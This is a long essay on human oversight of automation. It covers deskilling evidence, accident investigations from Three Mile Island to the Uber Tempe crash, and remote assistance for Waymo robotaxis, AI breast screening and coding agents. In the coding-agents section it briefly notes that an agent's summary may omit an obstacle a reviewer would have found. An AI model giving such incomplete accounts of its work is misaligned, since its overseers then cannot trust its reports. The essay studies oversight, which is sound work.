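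Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, those doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The harm might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian study may also have missed a loss of skill. AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, and some of them may have largely ignored it, which would have given them little opportunity to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

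A Japanese study makes the difference in design look less important. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms and followed the results for three years. The analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors moved between rooms with and without AI throughout, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. Yet their detection without AI didn't decline, and those who started with high detection rates improved.

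The doctors could have improved with experience over the three years, masking any loss of skill from dependence on AI. The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed, despite the researchers' attempts to match them. In the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team acknowledged that examinations without AI had found 31 invasive cancers, compared with 16 with AI, and thought that unmeasured differences between patients were the more likely reason. The team also wrote that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy vary too much in their methods to support definitive conclusions.

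*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence inconsistent. The press has often been more confident. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) writes that AI-driven deskilling "is starting to happen" and reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These worries may not reflect actual skill loss, because people are poor judges of their own abilities. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which airline pilots rated their manual flying higher than their performance justified.

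Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning some experts to work with AI and others to work without it for a year or more, then testing both groups without AI on the same cases. Neither the pilot studies nor the colonoscopy studies did this. Together they provide strong evidence that people who practise less perform worse, at least in the cockpit, but they don't establish how much of any decline automation caused.

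### Which skill an exception handler needs

Patients may be better off with AI even if doctors lose a modest amount of unaided skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, some of which were randomly assigned AI. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a relative gain of 4.9 points. If a hospital gained that much whenever its AI was on and lost the Polish study's six points whenever it was off, it would still find adenomas in more patients overall unless the AI was off about 45% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from very different groups of patients, but few hospitals would tolerate software that failed nearly that often.

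However, switching the AI off is a poor stand-in for an exception. For a polyp detector, an exception is a growth that the software fails to mark while running normally. Sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer, may be a common example. In the veterans' study, AI didn't improve their detection. The Polish study left them out of its main measure, and the researchers later agreed that any deskilling might be worse for these lesions because they take more mental effort to detect. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether doctors had become worse at finding the growths that AI misses, which is the skill they would most need as exception handlers.

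Handling exceptions in an office takes very little hand-eye skill, the kind that lasted best in pilots. A claims handler has to notice when a file doesn't make sense, work out why, and keep track of what has already happened. These abilities resemble those that Mengelkoch's pilots lost within four months and Casner's pilots struggled with. The evidence of decay is therefore strongest for diagnosis and related thinking, although it comes mainly from aviation and fairly small samples.

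Handlers who pool an office's difficult claims would keep practising diagnosis, unlike Mengelkoch's pilots, who did no flying at all, and Casner's, who never navigated by beacons. But the handlers would stop seeing ordinary claims, and none of these studies tested how long a person can recognise an odd case without regularly seeing normal ones.

Some skills also stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade says, they no longer need to, because the technology can deal with many of the complications. Navigation by radio beacon could become unnecessary in the same way if its replacements are reliable enough. Diagnosis seems less likely to become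 unnecessary while there are still exceptions, because someone has to work out what went wrong. The change Chehade describes also took many years, and during that time hospitals presumably still had older surgeons who could operate the traditional way.

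## What accident investigations show

Unlike skill tests, in which a researcher switches the automation off, accident reports show what people did when it stopped without warning, misled them or missed a danger. Investigators can often reconstruct these events second by second. Four accidents come up repeatedly in writing about the ironies of automation: one in a nuclear control room, two in airliners and one in a self-driving test car. The investigations give a more mixed picture than the usual accounts, in which operators had lost their skill or stopped paying attention.

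### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a blockage at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The automation shut down the turbine and the reactor and started backup pumps. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but then it jammed open and the reactor's cooling water began to escape. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that the backup pumps couldn't help at first because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

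The operators didn't know about the leak because they thought the relief valve had closed. A light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. No instrument measured the water in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank. Water was escaping through the top of that tank, so its level rose while the reactor was running short of water. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages.

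Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor. Within about five minutes the operators, who thought the reactor had too much water, cut the flow back sharply. The leak lasted about two hours and 20 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve on the same pipe, shortly after a supervisor from the next shift arrived. More than a third of the uranium melted.

At Three Mile Island, the automatic response was right and people overrode it, which complicates the case for having people handle exceptions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) wrote that without human failures the accident "would have been a minor incident". Newspapers had already reached a similar conclusion. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error in a headline.

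Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* quotes the commission's conclusion that the main problems were with people and not equipment. The commission included among these people the operators, the companies that built and ran the plant, and the agency that regulated it. It criticised the operators' training, the procedures and the control room. The training simulator couldn't reproduce what the operators saw, which was a rising water level in the tank while the pressure in the reactor fell.

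Three Mile Island therefore shows what can happen when operators don't know the current state of a plant, a problem made worse there by a confusing design. It is a poor example of lost skill, because the reactor had been in commercial operation for only three months and its operators hadn't spent years watching it run itself. They also had far more time to respond than a pilot or driver would, but for two hours it didn't help because they misunderstood what was happening in the plant.

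### Air France 447, 2009

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed sensors. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest.

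The less experienced of the two copilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough. A continuous stall warning began within 46 seconds of the disconnection. For most of that time, another alarm had been sounding because the aircraft had left its assigned altitude. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, which lasted 54 seconds.

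The captain returned just over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall had become worse, but the stall warning had just stopped because the measured speeds were so low that the computers treated them as invalid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

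Some displays also encouraged the wrong action. The flight director's steering cues disappeared, then came back with a nose-up command. BEA thought the pilot had probably followed this command and may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. The crew never started the airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which included turning the flight director off.

BEA found that neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. All three pilots had practised the airspeed problem in a simulator, but not at cruising height, where an aircraft has much less margin between too slow and too fast. Elish mentions the suggestion that deskilling was a primary reason they couldn't recover, and the popular account is that years of automation had made them forget how to fly, but they can't have lost a skill that nobody had taught them. Most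 of the pilots in Casner's simulator tests lowered the nose at the first stall warning, so it would also be wrong to treat this crew's response as typical.

The accident fits Bainbridge's point about sudden takeovers much better. The pilots had to take control at once, with unreliable airspeed readings, and work out what had happened while flying. The captain returned with a fresh view, like the supervisor at Three Mile Island, but he had not seen what led to the stall and had less than three minutes to reconstruct it.

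### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in good weather. The ground equipment that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew made a visual approach. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777 and had an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, and while trying to descend he chose an autopilot mode that started increasing engine power for a climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and reduced thrust to idle.

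Together, these actions put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep the chosen speed, in a mode that left the thrust alone. The crew thought it would still correct the speed, but according to Code7700, a website for pilots, it wouldn't. At 500 feet the speed was about right but still falling, and they had roughly half a minute to notice. One of them called for more speed seven seconds before impact, according to Scientific American's *Asiana Airlines Investigation Sets Its Sights on Safety Equipment, Pilot Behavior*. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that by the time they tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

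The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) attributed the 2013 Asiana crash at San Francisco to the crew, who managed the descent badly, unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, didn't monitor their speed and gave up the landing too late. It also listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor. Aerossurance's *Asiana Accident at San Francisco 6 July 2013* quotes the Board's finding that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made "mode error" more likely. A mode error is an action that suits the mode a person thinks the machine is in, but not the mode it is actually in.

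News reports tended to simplify this. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) says the pilots "inadvertently shut off the automatic throttle". The autothrottle was still on, but in a mode that no longer controlled the speed, which is harder to spot than a system that is off. Bainbridge wanted automation to "fail obviously", but the autothrottle was working as Boeing intended, and the pilots misunderstood how it was meant to work.

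Lost skill may also have contributed to the crash. A pilot in good practice should be able to land a 777 by eye on a clear day, and the NTSB criticised Asiana for discouraging its pilots from flying by hand. But this pilot was still learning the aircraft, so his difficulties could have come from unfamiliarity, lack of practice or both. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes a more careful diagnosis from Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, who said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

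### Tempe, 2018

The fourth accident involved an operator whose only job was to monitor the car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combined the car's data with video of its operator.

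| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle, and predicts each time that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
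| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, and holds back from braking for one second without alerting the operator | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Takes the wheel |

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause.

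The crash also involved several decisions by Uber. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the classification, so it kept losing track of where the woman was heading. Engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. If the hardest braking allowed couldn't prevent a collision, the software wouldn't brake that hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, mainly because of possible radar interference. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

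Uber's staffing made the operator's job harder too. Its test cars had carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when the company moved to one so it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's. Over ten months, the company's occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

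The pedestrian was an exception only for the software. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. The proposal for human exception handlers tends not to account for cases like this, in which the machine doesn't recognise a situation that people find ordinary.

The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency may have developed over the 73 times she had completed this route with the software driving. But she had started the show before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't gradually fade during the drive, the way participants' attention does in vigilance experiments. Unlike the participants in the complacency experiments, who neglected one assigned task for another, she was also breaking a rule. The Tempe crash is better evidence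 that a company can't leave a human monitor unsupervised than that nobody could have stayed alert.

An earlier event on the same trip supports this distinction between monitoring and escalation. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. In the crash, the software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. An alert then would have come too late for the operator to stop the car, so she had to notice the pedestrian without help to avoid hitting her.

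### Who gets the blame

Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern in how people explain such accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Aviation rules can lead to pilots being blamed without anyone intending it. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish writes that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the autopilot has still worked correctly, so the failure is counted as the pilot's.

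Tempe's police chief said within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors later decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She theorises that operators are most at risk of blame straight after a highly publicised accident, before the details are known.

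Her argument describes headlines better than official reports, which mostly spread responsibility more widely. It also doesn't show that the operator in Tempe was blameless. The operator had a job to do, probably had time to do it, and was watching television. But blaming only her is inadequate, because firing her would have left the one-second delay, the disabled brakes and the unwatched video in place. After the crash, Uber changed all three and went back to two operators per car.

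Employers can benefit from exception handlers by having someone to blame for mistakes. A hurried claims handler may catch few of the software's mistakes but will still have their name on the decision. An organisation could keep people in such jobs mainly to have someone to hold responsible, which would look like human control from outside but provide very little of it.

### The emergencies that end well

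Like the accidents that Strauch reviewed, these four exclude successful takeovers. If pilots take over from failing automation 1,000 times and save the aircraft 990 times, the accident files will contain only the ten failures, and someone who reads only those files will think that people almost never cope. The files would look the same if pilots had taken over only 20 times and saved the aircraft ten times.

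For two of the four accidents, there are records of people who had a similar problem and survived. BEA compared crew reports from 17 other occasions when airspeed readings failed in similar conditions. Many of these crews also found the situation hard to analyse. They rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many doubted the stall warning. So the confusion on flight 447 was fairly common, and its crew differed mainly in how they handled the aircraft. Some of the other crews concentrated first on holding a sensible pitch and thrust, which kept them safe while they worked out the problem.

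Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve also stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio. Its operators were misled at first too, but they found the leak after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which gave them a larger margin for error. The warning from this near miss never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Aviation's long-term safety record also fits poorly with a simple story of decline. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety* (2024) that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977. In 2018–2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, a risk about 39 times lower. Single years vary a lot because one crash can account for most of the deaths. The International Air Transport Association counted 244 deaths on board across 40.6 million flights in 2024, and the Air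 India crash in Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed almost as many people on board.

Cockpits became much more automated over those decades, but engines, weather forecasting, collision warnings and training also improved, so nobody can credit the whole fall to automation. The fall does show that any harm from deskilling was small compared with all these improvements combined. The invented office with deskilled staff also had a good record until conditions changed. Airlines also kept two trained pilots in the cockpit and tested them regularly throughout this period, and an employer who automates office work may do neither.

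One of the best-documented rescues began in November 2010, when an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst a few minutes after the aircraft left Singapore. Fragments damaged the aircraft's wiring, hydraulics, fuel system and brakes. The warning computers produced a long stream of messages, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them while the aircraft circled. When they tried to calculate whether they could stop on the runway, the software returned no result. They then realised that they had entered settings for a wet runway, although the runway was dry. Once they removed those settings, the software calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. None of the 469 people on board was hurt.

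The pilots handled a combination of failures that no designer had planned for, which is about as good an example as any of humans acting as exception handlers. But they had nearly two hours in the air, compared with the 46 seconds before the stall warning on flight 447, and the aircraft remained controllable. The cockpit also had five pilots instead of the usual three, because one captain was assessing the crew and another was supervising the assessor.

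## Records of AI systems that pass exceptions to people

Qantas 32 had five pilots for one aircraft. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had about 70 remote staff on duty for about 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one person for every 43 cars.

Waymo can manage with so few because its agents, unlike the operator in Tempe, don't monitor the cars. When a car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to a shared pool of agents, and an available agent with the right certification answers. An agent might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, confirm what a camera shows, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the suggestion. Waymo's head of operations wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey that an answer takes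 seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week at the time, or roughly 34 trips an hour for each agent on duty. If every trip produced one request that needed an answer, an agent would have less than two minutes for each request.

This arrangement addresses part of Bainbridge's concern that operators lose skills they rarely use. The agents answer live requests all day, train on simulations of real recorded events, and recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification until they retrain. Waymo also has a rarely needed tool that lets a specialist nudge a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used it outside training, so for that task the staff, much like operators of a very reliable plant, lack practice with real events.

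The work also changes as the software improves. Another driverless-car company, Motional, wrote to the senator that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a person first, and the car waits for the answer.

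Waymo described the day in a filing to California's utilities regulator, and the city gave its side in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Noon | First traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities are losing power |
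| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car then blocks |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | City staff call again, at about the time Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of incident reports |

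The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it manually. The total is a count of stops, not cars, although the county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

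Most of the requests were probably not about real exceptions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. With a small fleet and few broken lights, an unnecessary check took a few seconds of someone's time. In the blackout, thousands of precautionary requests had the same cause and arrived within a few hours. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

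People outside the company could see the stalled cars but had trouble reporting them. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and probably spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo therefore had two overloaded queues, one for its cars and one for people calling about them.

Some robotaxis were also blocking others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case. Agents who each answer one question and move on may never see the whole jam. Going by the earlier staffing arithmetic, extra staff would have shortened the queue, but they might not have solved this problem.

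Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about broken traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. In effect, it responded to a shortage of human attention by having the software decide more on its own. That seems reasonable for dark traffic lights, given how many junctions the cars had already crossed. Doing so wouldn't help if an earthquake blocked streets with rubble, which the software may not be able to handle.

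Zoox, a rival, told the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if they become overloaded. This more general precaution doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of an overload, but the company has to act early because cars already on the road still need somewhere to go. In San Francisco, the largest number of reports came after Waymo had suspended its service.

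### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

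Escalation worked as its designers would want until the agent replied. The car stopped in time, the software flagged its uncertainty, and the question quickly reached a trained agent. The agent answered incorrectly, although most drivers could have answered correctly from the street.

The NTSB hasn't determined why. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by Senator Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or saw outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely, because Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and the usual delay between a car and an American centre is about 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the car is stopped. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, so the agent may have hurried, but that is speculation.

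The incident also reveals a weakness in a safeguard that all seven companies described to the senator. Their software is supposed to ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker. This can work when the car has its own evidence, for example if the worker suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. In Austin, the software had referred the question to a worker because it was uncertain of the answer, so it had little basis for overruling the worker's reply.

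Remote staff can't help if the software doesn't recognise that something is wrong. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three cars drove into a construction closure on 5 November, and that the next day another car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. California then banned driverless Waymos from its freeways. A car that enters a closed lane has probably failed to recognise the closure, so nothing prompts it to request help.

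In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes, and again because they hadn't stayed stopped for police hand signals. Its interim remedy for the lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and resumed them in July.

None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. The cars can be much safer than people on average and still fail in situations that people find easy, but average safety matters more to most passengers.

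### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that dividing cases this way can work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial, AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one, who could see the score.

In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on the workload and the cancers found. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the final figures for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening.

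| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This still met the trial's target of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure. Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses, since some of the tumours will have grown after the scan. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed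 the women who had them.

The design probably explains much of this success. A radiologist looked at every scan, and the software only selected which ones got a second look, so someone could still find a tumour in a scan that the software had scored low. At Waymo, by contrast, an agent looks at a junction only if the software sends a request.

The radiologists also kept reading ordinary scans, so they stayed familiar with what a normal one looks like. They could take as long as a scan needed, because the situation didn't change while they looked at it. Screening appointments spread the difficult cases out, and no single event is likely to give many women tumours at once.

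MASAI is therefore weaker support for the proposal that people handle only the exceptions. A hospital could save far more work by letting the software clear low-scoring scans alone, but the trial can't show how many cancers the software would miss. The trial also didn't test whether radiologists who work this way for ten years would still be as good at reading scans without AI.

### Coding agents

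In software, the person who handles the exceptions is usually the one who assigned the task. Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

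Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so both the agent and the people were detecting problems. The data can't show how often people should have interrupted but didn't.

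Interviews give a better idea of what "stepping in" involves. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers rarely watched their agents work and put in most of their effort before the agent started or after it finished. Beforehand, they wrote instructions, listed things the agent must not delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test. While it ran, they relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent didn't get it back on track, so it was best to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

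Checking the finished code was harder, because the developers hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out how to make a change as small as a font size. After each correction, the developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have altered something else. Many took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, skimmed the output, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

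Other developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on the developer to know exactly how the code behaved. Several allowed agents far more freedom on prototypes than on products. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which they surely are for a throwaway demonstration. But a developer may also use them on code that matters, or an agent's summary may omit an obstacle that a reader of the code would have found.

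The interviews took place more than a year ago, and these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer tasks should make review harder, because the reviewer has to reconstruct more decisions at the end.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). "Steer" could mean anything from typing one sentence to spending a day correcting mistakes, so the 88% doesn't measure how often the AI failed. But people there take part in about seven out of eight changes, so they aren't yet just exception handlers. This involvement should also help developers stay in practice, though more at directing and reviewing than at writing code.

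### Phone calls and acne treatments

Employers can also misjudge how much work an AI system will leave for people. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it hadn't adequately considered all the relevant factors when it decided the jobs weren't needed.

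The reversal shows how quickly an employer can cut its exception handlers on the basis of one encouraging number. The bot may still have worked well, since it could have handled 2,000 calls a week while other calls increased by more than that. The bank's mistake was easy to notice because callers had to wait and the union had members answering the phones. If a company cut the people who catch rare errors in finished files, years might pass before anyone noticed the mistake.

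A pilot program in Utah reduces human review more carefully. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

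The early reviews can detect common errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could still be as high as 0.6%. These are 95% upper limits, and they assume that the physician notices every mistake and that later patients are similar. A dangerous condition that resembles acne in one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear during this period. The weekly sample would usually miss it too, because if the physician checked 50 of 1,000 prescriptions, any single error would have a 5% chance of being in the sample.

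This schedule may be good enough for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin and most mistakes should be mild, but it would be reckless for a drug that can kill.

### Who notices, how much time they have, and whether cases bunch

These deployments differ most in how an exception comes to a person's attention.

| Deployment | Who detects the exception | Time for the person | Whether exceptions arrive together |
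| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | The software, or else police and other people on the street | Seconds, while the car waits in traffic | Yes, when one event affects many cars |
| MASAI | A radiologist sees every scan, and the software picks some for a second reader | No outside process sets the pace | Rarely, because appointments spread them out |
| Coding agents | The developer, automated tests or the agent | Flexible, but limited by the volume of code | Sometimes, when one early mistake affects later work |
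| Commonwealth Bank | Often the customer, who wants a person | Minutes, with other callers waiting | Probably, for example when a service fails |
| Utah pilot | The physician at first, later the physician's sample or the patient | Ample, though after the first 100 patients the prescription has already gone out | Possibly, if the software repeats an error, but seldom urgently |

In MASAI, detection didn't depend entirely on the software. That may matter more than anything else in the table, because extra time can't help with a case that nobody sees. It also limited how much work the software saved, since radiologists still had to do more than half of the readings.

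Bunching is easier to handle when the cases can wait. If an AI prescriber made the same mild error for 200 acne patients, a physician could spend a week contacting them. Two hundred driverless cars stopped at junctions can't wait that long, so the company needs spare staff, fewer cars on the road, or software that can at least move a stopped car out of the way without human help.

### What company records leave out

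All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't informative because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That objection is fair, but Waymo could publish how many requests agents answered and how many of those answers changed what a car did. It treats those numbers as confidential too.

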